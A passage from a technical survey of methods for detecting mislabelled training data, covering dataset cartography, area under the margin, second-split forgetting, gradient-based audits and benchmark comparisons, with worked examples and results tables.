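Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, average the record instead of counting changes in it. Their *confidence* is the mean probability of the given label over all E epochs:

confidence = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_E) / E

*Variability* is the standard deviation of the same probabilities, and *correctness* is the share of epochs in which the model predicts the given label. A *data map* plots every example by its variability and confidence. Most examples are *easy to learn*, with high confidence and low variability. Those with high variability are *ambiguous*, and those with low confidence and low variability are *hard to learn*.

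With two classes, a margin of m corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)) for the given label. Pictures A and C therefore have confidences of 0.68 and 0.65, while the mislabelled picture B has 0.28. A and B both have a variability of 0.27, so variability does not separate them.

Swayamdipta and colleagues made data maps by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on four text datasets. One was WinoGrande, in which the model must choose which of two people or things completes a sentence. They flipped 1% of its labels, choosing only easy-to-learn examples so that a flip would not correct an existing error. After retraining, the flipped examples moved towards lower confidence.

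They then trained a simple classifier to recognise flipped labels from the confidence score alone. It made no mistakes on similar test data, while a classifier that used only variability had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 70%. This was an easy test, because flipping the label of an easy example produces an unusually obvious error.

A harder test was to apply the confidence classifier to the original labels. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of 500,000 in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the researchers then labelled a sample of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing the given labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. In SNLI the shares were 76% and 4%. These figures include examples that have no clear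 answer, so the share of errors may be much lower. The WinoGrande result is also based on at most 31 flagged examples. One clear error was a sentence saying that Jason, unlike Joel, got into financial trouble because someone had managed their money poorly. The label identified that person as Joel instead of Jason.

Most labels in the hard-to-learn region are correct. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model only on the hardest third of WinoGrande, it reached 77.9% accuracy on the validation set. A model trained on a random third reached 73.3%, and one trained on everything reached 79.7%. If most labels in the hardest third had been wrong, the model would probably have learned to choose the wrong option.

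Low confidence can also indicate that people disagree. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that annotators agreed less on lower-confidence examples in the part of SNLI that has several human labels per example. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports a similar pattern for images. Images that annotators agreed on were mostly easy to learn, while those they disagreed on were spread across much more of the map.

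The order of right and wrong predictions may help to separate label errors from hard examples. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) found that a network's predictions for mislabelled images mostly differ from the given label throughout training, while those for hard but correctly labelled images tend to alternate between matching the label and not. Prediction entropy, a measure of the network's uncertainty, could not reliably separate the two groups on its own.

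### The area under the margin

Pleiss and colleagues average the margin instead of the probability. If M(t) is an example's margin after epoch t, its *area under the margin* (AUM) over T epochs is:

AUM = (M(1) + M(2) + … + M(T)) / T

The name comes from a plot of the logits over time, in which the AUM corresponds to the area between the curve for the given label and the highest of the other curves. The area counts as negative wherever the given label's curve is the lower of the two.

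Picture A has an AUM of 1.125, the average of −1, 0.5, 2 and 3. Picture B has an AUM of −1.375, the average of −3, −2.5, −1 and 1, even though the network ends up predicting its given label. Picture C has an AUM of 0.75, so the hard but correct example scores much closer to the ordinary dog than to the mislabelled bird.

Averaging also reduces noise. Pleiss and colleagues plotted the margins of a correctly labelled and a mislabelled picture, and the two curves crossed several times during training. The running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs. When the team trained networks of different designs on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, the networks' AUM rankings had a correlation of more than 98%, compared with only about 75% for rankings by the margin at a single point in training.

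#### Threshold samples

A ranking by AUM still needs a cut-off to separate suspected errors from the other examples. Zero would be a poor choice, because up to 40% of the correctly labelled pictures in a noisy version of CIFAR-100 had a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues therefore create examples they know are mislabelled and use the AUMs of those examples to set the cut-off.

The area under the margin method adds an extra class and moves some randomly chosen training examples into it. In a dataset of ten classes, these *threshold samples* might include a bird, a truck and a frog, all labelled "class 11". Since the pictures have nothing in common that sets them apart from the rest, the network can fit the extra label only by memorising each one. With N examples and c real classes, the extra class gets N/(c + 1) examples, about as many as an average class.

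Giving the threshold samples random labels from the existing classes would be worse than giving them an invented class, because some of the new labels would be right by accident. Suppose 40% of the labels in a ten-class dataset of 45,000 pictures are wrong. About 4,090 pictures would serve as threshold samples, including about 1,640 that were already mislabelled. If each of these 1,640 got one of the other nine labels at random, about 180 would get their true label. These would make up more than 4% of the threshold samples, and most would have a high AUM. A cut-off near the top of the threshold samples' AUM range would then fall among correctly labelled pictures. This cannot happen with the invented class, because no picture truly belongs to it. The invented class also interferes less with learning the real ones.

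The full procedure has five steps:

1. Move N/(c + 1) randomly chosen examples into the extra class.
2. Train a network until the first drop in the learning rate, recording the margin of every example after each epoch.
3. Find the 99th percentile of the threshold samples' AUMs, the value that only 1% of them exceed.
4. Flag every other example whose AUM is at or below this value.
5. Repeat the procedure with different threshold samples, so that the examples moved in the first run also get a verdict.

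The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Many training schedules reduce it sharply at fixed points, after which the network settles on a solution and memorises the remaining examples. Stopping before the first drop avoids most of this memorisation. In the CIFAR experiments, the first drop came at epoch 150 of 300, so the two runs together took about as much computation as training one network fully. Pleiss and colleagues also reduced the batch size from 256 to 64 when computing the AUM, because they found that more random updates reduced memorisation.

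The exact percentile has a fairly small effect on test error. On CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, lowering it from the 99th to the 90th raised the final test error from 39% to 41%.

#### Results with uniform noise

Pleiss and colleagues added uniform noise to the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and small pictures. When the noise level was high, precision and recall were both at least 90%. Detection was hardest on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet when few labels were wrong. They then deleted the flagged examples and trained a 32-layer network on the rest. The table compares its test error, in percent, with that of networks trained on all the labels or only the correct ones.

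| Dataset | Wrong labels | All labels | After AUM cleaning | Only correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 43.3 | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 83.4 | 45.6 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 62.5 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 91.8 | 68.3 | 55.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40% | 66.3 | 55.3 | 56.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 80% | 92.4 | 79.2 | 71.2 |

At 40% noise, AUM cleaning did slightly better on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet than removing exactly the labels the researchers had corrupted. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that it also removed pictures that were mislabelled or ambiguous in the original datasets. At 80% noise, it still helped a lot but did much worse than removing exactly the corrupted labels.

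#### Results on real datasets

The method also helped on some datasets without artificially added label errors. On a 50-class subset of the WebVision web images, it flagged 17.8% of the images, and removing them reduced test error from 21.4% to 19.8%. On the original CIFAR-100, it flagged 13.0%, and removing them reduced error from 33.0% to 31.8%. Removing the same number of CIFAR-100 images at random increased the error, as did removing many more or many fewer images in order of AUM. On the full ImageNet, the method flagged 2.7% of the images, and removing them barely changed the error, from 24.2% to 24.4%.

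A lower test error shows that the flagged examples did more harm than good as a group, but not that 13% of the labels in CIFAR-100 are wrong. Some of the flagged pictures may be correctly labeled but too blurry or unusual for a small network to learn anything useful from them.

#### Results with one-sided noise

Pleiss and colleagues also tested systematic noise, which is harder to handle than uniform noise. Every mislabeled example in a class was given the label of one assigned neighbouring class. With 20% of the labels wrong, precision and recall remained high, and cleaning CIFAR-10 reduced test error from 23.7% to 10.3%. With 40% wrong, recall was low, and cleaning reduced error only from 43.7% to 41.3%. A network trained on the correct labels alone had an error of 10.8%.

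A simplified calculation shows why the threshold samples fail here. Suppose the network learns how often birds get each label but does not memorise individual pictures. The margin is then the logarithm of the ratio between two label frequencies. If 60% of birds have the label "bird" and 40% have the label "dog", a mislabelled bird has a margin of ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.4. Once the threshold samples are created, about 9% of all birds have the extra label and 55% still have the label "bird", so a bird with the extra label has a margin of ln(0.09/0.55), or −1.8. The mislabelled birds have a higher margin than the threshold samples, so the method keeps them.

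With 40% uniform noise, by contrast, each wrong label applies to only 4.4% of birds. A mislabelled bird has a margin of ln(0.044/0.6), or −2.6, which is below the threshold samples' average of −1.8, so the method flags it. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the real cut-off is near the top of the threshold samples' range, not at their average. For 20% one-sided noise, a mislabelled bird has a margin of −1.4 and the threshold samples average −2.1. The calculation therefore predicts that the method will fail here too, although the gap is half as large as for 40% one-sided noise. In the experiment, the method still worked.

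Pleiss and colleagues doubt that such extreme one-sided noise is common in practice, and suggest that constructing the threshold samples differently might handle it. But milder forms occur whenever annotators tend to confuse the same two classes.

### Second-split forgetting

Rare examples are a problem for all these scores because a network may learn them as slowly as mislabeled ones. To try to separate the two, Maini and colleagues divide a dataset at random into halves A and B, train a network on A until it fits every label, and then continue training on B alone. The *second-split forgetting time* of an example in A is the first epoch of this second stage after which the network never again predicts the example's given label. A short forgetting time suggests that the label is wrong.

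Training on the second half should affect mislabelled and rare examples differently. That half contains many correctly labelled birds, and learning from them pushes the network to predict "bird" for the bird labelled "dog" in the first half. A dog of a very rare breed may have no close counterpart in the second half, so little pushes the network to change its prediction. Maini and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model. If the second half contains no errors or rare examples, the model goes through a period when it has probably forgotten the mislabelled example but still classifies the rare one correctly. With unlimited further training, it forgets both.

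To test the idea on pictures, they grouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 larger ones and made some subclasses much rarer than others, with 32 to 500 pictures each. The rarity of a subclass strongly affected how long the network took to learn its examples in the first stage, but hardly affected how long it took to forget them. Separately, they combined MNIST digits with the more complex CIFAR-10 pictures and gave 10% of each set wrong labels. The network learned many correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures as slowly as the mislabelled ones, but it forgot the mislabelled ones much sooner.

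Forgetting time detected wrong labels with an AUC of 0.94 on CIFAR-10 with 10% noise, compared with 0.74 for learning time. Mean confidence during ordinary training did just as well, with 0.95. The main advantage of second-split forgetting is therefore that it spares correct examples that are useful for training. When Maini and colleagues deleted the slowest-learned examples from clean data, accuracy fell more than when they deleted examples at random, while deleting the fastest-forgotten examples reduced it less.

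The method also worked on text. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on one half of a collection of film-review sentences, then on the other half. They published a list of ten sentences that the model had forgotten by the third epoch, and all ten were mislabelled. For example, "Lacks depth" was labelled "positive".

The method depends on the learning rate in the second stage. If the rate is very low, the network learns the new data without forgetting the old, and if it is very high, the network can forget almost everything. Networks can also forget correctly labelled examples early. One trained to tell horses from aeroplanes quickly forgot horses against blue backgrounds and aeroplanes against green ones, because it had learned to use background colour as a shortcut, which was misleading in these pictures.

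### Fine-tuned language models

Most of these methods were first used on image networks trained from scratch for a hundred epochs or more. Developers now often fine-tune a pretrained model for only a few epochs, and the model can memorise wrong labels quickly. They may also lower the learning rate gradually, which leaves no first drop at which to stop.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, show how much the timing matters. They fine-tuned a pretrained image model on a version of CIFAR-10 in which about 40% of the human labels were wrong. After two epochs, the model disagreed with 39.5% of the labels, almost exactly the true error rate in the sample. After 40 epochs, it disagreed with 0.6%. The loss ranks examples in the same order as self-confidence, and its AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.76 over the same period. *Benchmarking noisy label detection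 methods* (2025) points out that it is difficult to choose the best moment or other training settings without some verified labels.

Li and colleagues propose a way to find label errors after the model has memorised them. It uses the gradient of each example's loss, which shows how the example would change the model's weights. Memorising a label makes this gradient small but largely preserves its pattern across the weights. The method takes the absolute values of the gradient, scales them to add up to one, and averages these patterns for each given label. For a bird labelled "dog", it finds the other class with the most similar average pattern, which is usually "bird". It then recalculates the gradient as if the label were "bird" and flags the example if the new pattern fits the "bird" class better than the old one fitted "dog".

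The method worked less well on text than on images. Li and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, the similar model DeBERTa and the language model Qwen3-1.7B on datasets with about 40% wrong labels. The method's AUC averaged 0.72 across nine combinations of model and dataset, compared with about 0.95 on images. Other scores that used only the final model were close to guessing, at 0.53 to 0.58. TracIn, which adds up a gradient-based score over several saved versions of the model, reached 0.76, but the difference between it and the new method was not statistically significant.

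*DynClean* (2025) applies the AUM to *named entity recognition*, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in text. Its training labels come from automatically matching text against lists of known names. This matching misses names that are not on the lists and confuses names with several meanings, for example by labelling "Washington" as a person where it means an organisation. DynClean uses separate threshold samples for phrases labelled as names and phrases labelled as ordinary text, because the two groups contain different kinds of errors.

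On a collection of news articles, cleaning the data in this way raised RoBERTa's F1 score from 76.1% to 85.5%. The result depended heavily on which model supplied the training dynamics. The best version used a RoBERTa model trained on only some of the phrases labelled as ordinary text, which reduced the influence of names that the labels had missed. With dynamics from a standard RoBERTa model, the score after cleaning was only 78.6%. A model that has already learned the errors as a rule detects them poorly. DynClean also relied on human-labelled data to choose its cut-offs, unlike the original AUM method. Replacing the AUM with mean confidence reduced the F1 score by 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points across four datasets.

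In *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification*, Mekky, El Zeftawy and colleagues (2026) used correctness to look for a different kind of error. Their tweets were labelled with the author's country. They trained one classifier per country to judge whether a tweet would be acceptable in that country's dialect, and treated most tweets from other countries as unacceptable. Many of these "unacceptable" labels were wrong, because the same sentence can sound natural in several countries.

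Mekky and colleagues asked a native speaker from each of six countries to check tweets with different levels of correctness. The Egyptian speaker accepted 51 of 60 tweets that were labelled unacceptable in Egyptian Arabic and that the classifier had got wrong at least once, compared with two of ten that it had always got right. The sample contained equal numbers from each level of correctness, so these counts do not measure what share of all such labels are wrong. The flags were less reliable for tweets labelled acceptable. The Egyptian speaker agreed with the label for 36 of the 60 that the classifier had got wrong at least once. Mekky and colleagues suggest that the classifier got these tweets wrong because tweets labelled unacceptable far outnumbered them.

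Training dynamics also depend on where the texts come from. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) compared data maps for human-made datasets with maps for datasets generated by language models. For sentiment classification, data from Gemma 27B produced a similar map to the human data. For a task in which a text can express several emotions, the generated data had no hard-to-learn examples. A cut-off that works for human-made data may therefore not suit generated data.

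Developers can record a similar margin when they fine-tune a language model on human preferences. In direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the margin measures how far training has shifted the model towards favouring the preferred answer over the rejected one. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked this margin for two small language models trained on data in which a majority and a minority of people had conflicting preferences. The margins for majority preferences rose, while those for minority preferences stayed negative and kept falling. A mislabelled picture would show a similar pattern, but here the labels correctly recorded what the minority preferred.

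## Which detection method finds the most errors?

To compare detection methods fairly, researchers need to know beforehand which labels are wrong. They can add errors to a clean dataset or have people recheck a noisy one, but for a long time they seldom ran several methods on the same examples. Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022) complained in *Annotation Error Detection* that researchers often introduced a new method for text with its own new dataset and compared it with few others. They reimplemented 18 methods from 25 years of research and ran them on nine English datasets, some with one label per text and others with labels on single words or names.

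A few of the 18 methods need no trained model. One compares the labels given to a word each time it appears in the same context and flags any label that differs from the others. This suits tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, where short phrases recur, but not film reviews, which rarely repeat. Most of the other methods rely on a model's predictions and also work on images.

Klie and colleagues also separated methods that flag labels as errors from methods that give each label a score. In their software, nessie, confident learning flags labels, while the mean confidence from a data map is a score. A flagging method produces a list of fixed length, and a difference in length alone can make it look better or worse than a rival, so a fair test has to compare lists of equal length.

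### Three choices behind every score

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Henrique Pickler, Jorge Kamassury and Danilo Silva, October 2025, later revised) compares detection methods on images and on tables of measurements. It describes each method by three choices: whether the model was trained on the example being checked, how to measure the model's disagreement with the given label, and how to combine measurements from different epochs.

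| Method | Model trained on the example? | Measure of disagreement | Combination over epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-loss selection | Yes | Loss on the given label | None (latest epoch) |
| Dataset cartography | Yes | Probability of the given label | Average probability |
| AUM | Yes | Margin | Average margin |
| Disagreement count | Yes | Whether the model predicts another class | Share of epochs |
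| Confident learning | Usually no | Probabilities against class thresholds | None (one saved model) |
| Averaged-probability margin | Yes | Margin | Average the probabilities, then take the margin |

Confident learning fits this scheme only loosely, because its thresholds depend on the whole dataset and not just on the example.

*Small-loss selection* treats the examples with the lowest loss as correctly labelled, because networks learn shared patterns before they memorise exceptions. Its best-known form, Co-Teaching, trains two networks together. In each batch, each network selects its lowest-loss examples for the other to train on, since a network that chose its own training examples would tend to reinforce its own mistakes. DivideMix works similarly but selects examples once per epoch, after fitting a statistical model that splits the losses into a low group and a high group. The benchmark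 tests only the loss score, on a single network with ordinary training, so its results don't show how well either full method performs.

The last row of the table is a combination that Pickler and colleagues introduced. It averages the probabilities over the epochs and then computes the margin, while the AUM computes the margin in each epoch and then averages. Suppose a network gives two pictures labelled "dog" a "dog" probability of 0.3 in each of two epochs. It gives the first picture 0.6 for "bird" and 0.1 for "cat" both times. The second picture gets the same probabilities in the first epoch, but those for "bird" and "cat" are swapped in the second. Both pictures have a margin of ln(0.3/0.6), or −0.7, in each epoch, so they get the same scores from the AUM and from cartography. If the probabilities are averaged first, the first picture's margin is still −0.7, but the second has 0.3 for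 "dog" against 0.35 for each of the other classes, a margin of only −0.15. This difference is useful because one would expect a mislabelled bird to have the same rival class each time, while a rival that keeps changing suggests a difficult picture.

### Results in 17 settings

Six of the benchmark's 17 settings use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with added errors. Seven use tables of measurements, such as sensor readings, with 20% uniform noise. The other four use images with real errors. Two of these come from CIFAR-10N, for which three people relabelled every CIFAR-10 training image. Its "aggregate" labels are the majority vote, and its "worst" labels use a wrong answer if anyone gave one. The other two are Clothing1M, which has shopping photographs labelled from the text around them, and Food-101N, which has web images labelled with the search term that found them.

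Pickler and colleagues trained fairly small networks from scratch and ranked the examples with 25 scores. For each score, they flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels and counted the share of wrong labels missed. Because the numbers of flags and errors are equal, precision and recall are the same. If 10,000 of 50,000 labels are wrong, a method that misses 17.7% of them finds 8,230 errors and flags 1,770 correct labels. Flagging at random would miss 80%. The test gives every method the true error rate, which nobody knows in practice, so it measures how well a method ranks labels, not how well it chooses a cut-off. The AUM is therefore tested without its threshold samples.

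The table shows the percentage of wrong labels missed in the ten image settings. In one-sided (pair-flip) noise, all of a class's errors again have the same wrong label. The last column gives the best result from four rules applied to cross-validated predictions: simple disagreement, the confident joint and the two pruning rules.

| Dataset and noise | Wrong labels | Averaged-probability margin | AUM | Cartography | Small loss | Confident learning (best of four) |
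|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one-sided | 20% | 6.1 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 23.1 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 20% | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 50% | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-100, one-sided | 20% | 17.7 | 22.2 | 41.4 | 49.3 | 37.7 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 20% | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 12.6 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 50% | 8.8 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | 9% | 23.4 | 23.9 | 25.2 | 33.9 | 29.5 |
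| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40% | 12.6 | 13.1 | 15.4 | 15.8 | 16.5 |
| Clothing1M | 38% | 28.4 | 29.1 | 31.6 | 32.3 | 33.1 |
| Food-101N | 19% | 35.1 | 37.7 | 33.1 | 43.8 | 44.5 |

The choice of method matters little under uniform noise. The AUM scored highest in all four image settings with this noise, but by less than one percentage point over the averaged-probability margin. The methods differ more under one-sided noise, especially with 100 classes. Unlike the margin, cartography uses only the probability of the given label, so it can't distinguish an image whose remaining probability is spread over many classes from one where most of it is on one other class.

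Averaging over epochs also helps. On CIFAR-100 with one-sided noise, the margin at a single epoch missed 29.6% of the errors, compared with 22.2% for the average margin and 17.7% for the margin of the averaged probabilities. The disagreement count, which is the reverse of cartography's correctness, also missed 17.7%. Scoring each example by the first epoch in which the network predicts its given label did much worse, missing 25.8%, probably because one lucky prediction then determines the score.

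The averaged-probability margin came first or nearly tied for first in six of the 17 settings. On a small table of fetal heart recordings, it missed 30.6% of the errors, while CTRL, which groups examples by the shape of their loss curves, missed 20.9%. Pickler and colleagues therefore overstate the margin's performance when they describe it as near-optimal in all 17 settings. CTRL missed the smallest share of errors in four of the seven tabular settings and on CIFAR-10 with one-sided noise, but its four versions missed between 30% and 44% on the aggregate CIFAR-10N labels. The averaged-probability margin is a sensible default because it rarely does badly, at least on images.

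Human errors were harder to find than artificially added ones. On CIFAR-10, the best score missed 7% of the errors with 20% uniform noise, but 23% of those in the aggregate human labels. This is partly because errors are rarer in the human labels, so the same number of false flags takes up a larger share of the list. The human errors that survive a majority vote are also likely to be on confusing pictures. Results from added noise can therefore be a poor guide to a real dataset. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of scanned documents, reports that confident learning estimated that 2% to 6% of the test labels were wrong, while a review found that 11.8% were wrong or doubtful.

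### Is cross-validation worth the cost?

Cross-validation prevents a model from memorising the labels it will be used to check, but in this benchmark it usually made detection worse. On CIFAR-100 with one-sided noise, the AUM missed 22.2% of the errors when the network trained on every example and 35.5% with cross-validation. Pickler and colleagues suggest that this is because each model trains on less data, and because the models may differ in how confident they are, which distorts a ranking that mixes their predictions.

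Cross-validation has had mixed effects on confident learning. On CIFAR-100 with one-sided noise, pruning by noise rate missed 29.6% of the errors without cross-validation and 37.7% with it. On the aggregate CIFAR-10N labels, it missed 77.0% without cross-validation and 41.6% with it. On three tabular datasets where the networks had memorised many wrong labels, cross-validation also improved scores computed from a single epoch. Averaging over epochs improved them more and needed only one training run.

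The fixed list length could have put confident learning at a disadvantage, since its rules determine their own list lengths. Pickler and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at each rule's own length. On CIFAR-100 with one-sided noise, pruning by noise rate missed 16.7% of the errors, while a list of the same length from the averaged-probability margin missed 2.9%.

Using verified labels to choose which epochs to average reduced the share of errors missed on the worst CIFAR-10N labels only from 12.6% to 11.5%, even with 10% of the training labels verified. A reviewer's time is better spent checking the flagged examples.

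### When only the finished model is available

A company that takes over a trained model may receive its training data but no record of the training. By then the model has usually memorised the wrong labels, so its predictions match almost all of them, as in the fine-tuning experiment of Li and colleagues. In that experiment, 39.4% of the labels were wrong, but even a vote among each picture's ten nearest neighbours in the model's feature space gave an estimated error rate of only 9.0%.

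Gradients are another possible source of evidence. TracIn, from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, estimates how much each training example has lowered the loss on another example. A small training step on example z changes the loss on example z′ by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of their gradients. Adding this up over k saved versions of the model gives:

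influence of z on z′ = η_1 g_1(z)·g_1(z′) + … + η_k g_k(z)·g_k(z′)

Here η is the learning rate and g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. An example's *self-influence* is its influence on its own loss, so each dot product becomes the squared length of the example's gradient. Mislabeled examples tend to have high self-influence because similar examples do not help the network learn their labels.

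Garima and colleagues tested self-influence ranking on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the labels to the wrong class to which a well-trained model gave the highest probability. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the errors, compared with less than 50% for two earlier influence methods. Computing the score requires models saved earlier in training, because gradients shrink as the network fits its labels.

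#### The label-swap audit

The method that Li and colleagues propose for finished models, which they call the label-swap audit, gets around the shrinking because it compares the patterns of gradients and ignores their size. For an example with label y and gradient g(y) in the last four blocks of the network, the pattern is:

q(y) = |g(y)| / (sum of all entries of |g(y)|)

An example's fit to label y is the cosine similarity between q(y) and the average pattern of the examples labelled y, minus the highest cosine similarity between q(y) and the average pattern of any other class. The audit flags an example if it fits the label of the closest other class better than its given label.

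Swapping the label works because an example's gradient depends on both the picture and the label. A bird labelled "dog" has a bird's features and a dog's label, so its gradient matches neither class well. Relabelling it "bird" makes the features and label match. The test needs no threshold because it compares two numbers for the same example.

Li and colleagues prove that the pattern does not depend directly on how well the model has fitted the label. If p is the probability of the given label, the gradient is −(1 − p) times the gradient of d, where d is the given label's logit minus a weighted average of the other logits. Each of the other classes is weighted by its share of the remaining probability. As the model fits the label, 1 − p approaches zero, but this factor multiplies every entry equally, so dividing by the total cancels it.

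In the first section's example, the network gave a bird mislabelled "dog" probabilities of 0.84 for "bird", 0.11 for "dog" and 0.04 for "cat". Training on that label pushes the three logits with strengths of 0.84, 0.89 and 0.04, which are 48%, 50% and 2% of the total. If the network then memorises the label and gives "dog" 0.99, with the rest split between "bird" and "cat" in the same ratio as before, the pushes become almost 90 times weaker but their shares stay the same. Self-influence depends on the squared length of the gradient, so it would fall by a factor of nearly 8,000.

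The proof covers only this one factor. Training also changes the network's features and the ratio between the other classes. Both affect the pattern, so the choice of layers matters. Across 11 sets of noisy labels, the audit had an average AUC of 0.957 after two epochs and 0.654 at the end of training when it used only the final classification layer. When it used the last four blocks, its average AUC was still 0.958 at the end, apparently because memorisation alters the earlier blocks less.

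On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, the audit of the finished model flagged 28.9% of the examples. About 97% of the flagged labels were wrong, and these made up 72% of all the errors. The flagged share is usually below the error rate, because the audit misses more wrong labels than it falsely flags. The table compares the audit's AUC with those of other scores for an image model, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

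| Labels | Wrong labels | Loss, finished model | Label swap, finished model | TracIn, five saved models | Confident learning, four extra models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | 8.3% | 0.880 | 0.958 | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 39.4% | 0.757 | 0.965 | 0.934 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 58.4% | 0.757 | 0.995 | 0.842 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-100N, human | 41.3% | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.920 | 0.925 |
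| CIFAR-100, one-sided | 39.9% | 0.590 | 0.935 | 0.709 | 0.691 |

Among scores that use only the finished model, label swapping had the highest AUC in all 22 combinations of image model and noisy labels in the main experiment. Its overall AUC was about level with TracIn's (0.949 and 0.935). Small-loss selection, a much simpler method, did better when an early version of the model was available, from before it memorised the training labels. In three of the first four rows of the table, the plain loss after epoch 2 had a higher AUC than any score listed.

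### Why the two studies rate confident learning differently

In the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues, confident learning performs worse than methods that need less computation. Li and colleagues find it about as good as their own audit, with an average AUC of 0.969 against 0.958 over 11 sets of noisy labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. Cleaning the data with either method and retraining also gave almost the same test accuracy, 90.3% and 90.2%.

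Much of the difference probably comes from the models. The benchmark's nine-layer network reached 68.8% test accuracy after training on CIFAR-100 with one-sided noise. A model that misclassifies almost a third of clean pictures will disagree with many correct labels, and cross-validation weakens it further by leaving it less training data. The vision transformer reached 90.8% on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. It had already learned most of its visual features from ImageNet, so it lost little when a quarter of the pictures were missing from its training data. Li and colleagues also trained the cross-validation models for only ten epochs.

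The studies also compared different methods. Li and colleagues compared confident learning with TracIn and with scores from a model that had memorised its labels, but not with the AUM, cartography or averaged probabilities. Their results therefore do not contradict the benchmark's finding that these last three do better.

The studies also measure success differently. The AUC depends on the whole ranking, while the benchmark counts only the errors near the top. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a score ranks all of them just below 50 correct ones. The AUC is 900/950, or 0.95, which is high, but the first 50 flags contain no errors, so the method's miss rate on the benchmark would be 100%. Li and colleagues also calculated the AUC from self-confidence alone, which leaves out the class thresholds. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) likewise uses cleanlab's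 ranking score, rather than its list of flags, to represent confident learning. A result for "confident learning" may therefore be weak evidence about the confident joint.

The two studies do agree about one-sided noise. When Li and colleagues moved 40% of the labels in every CIFAR-100 class to one similar class, confident learning found 67% of the errors, but only 56% of its flags were correct. The label-swap audit found slightly fewer errors, 64%, but 95% of its flags were correct. A strong pretrained model does not remove this weakness.

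### Choosing a method

Someone about to train a neural network on the data can record its predictions during training and use the averaged-probability margin. This takes little extra storage, because only a running total of each example's probabilities has to be kept. With a pretrained model that learns the task in one or two epochs, the loss from an early saved version may be enough. In either case, training should not continue long after accuracy on held-out data stops improving.

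Confident learning is useful for models that have no epochs to record, such as decision trees, and for services that return only probabilities. It needs several training runs to check a training set, but no extra training to check a separate test set, since a model trained on the other data already gives out-of-sample predictions. On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, confident learning found about 81% of the errors, judging by its precision and the length of its list, compared with 72% for the label-swap audit. It also produced more false flags, so it suits a reviewer who wants to find as many errors as possible.

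If only the finished model and its training data remain, the label-swap audit is the best of the tested methods for images. It checked 5,000 images in 14 seconds on one graphics processor, while the extra training for confident learning took about 23 minutes. The audit is much less reliable on text, and checking 5,000 texts took 16 minutes for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. It requires access to the model's weights, but the data can stay with their owner, who sends the auditor 2K + 4 numbers per example, where K is the number of classes, plus two numbers per class. If models saved at several points in training are available, TracIn is an alternative, though it did poorly when most labels were wrong or all the errors went in the same direction.

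## How many flagged labels turn out to be wrong when people check?

In a real dataset, people have to check the flagged examples to decide which labels are wrong. Northcutt and colleagues organised such a check in 2021 for ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound, concentrating on the test sets. Errors there matter because researchers use test sets to compare models, and a correct prediction is scored as a mistake when the label is wrong.

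### The audit of ten test sets

"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" used confident learning to estimate how many labels in each dataset were wrong. It then flagged that number of examples, starting with the most negative normalised margin. To get out-of-sample predictions, the paper usually trained a model on the training set and fine-tuned that model on the test set with cross-validation. It audited QuickDraw, Amazon Reviews and Caltech-256 in full because they have no separate test set.

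Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then judged each flagged example. Each worker saw the example next to typical members of two classes, the one given by the label and the one suggested by the model. The two classes appeared in random order, and the worker could choose either, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five workers chose the given label alone, Northcutt and colleagues counted the label as an error. Each judgement took about five seconds, and the whole check cost $1,623.

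| Dataset | Content | Flags checked | Confirmed | Share confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 2,360 | 458 | 19% | 1.54% |
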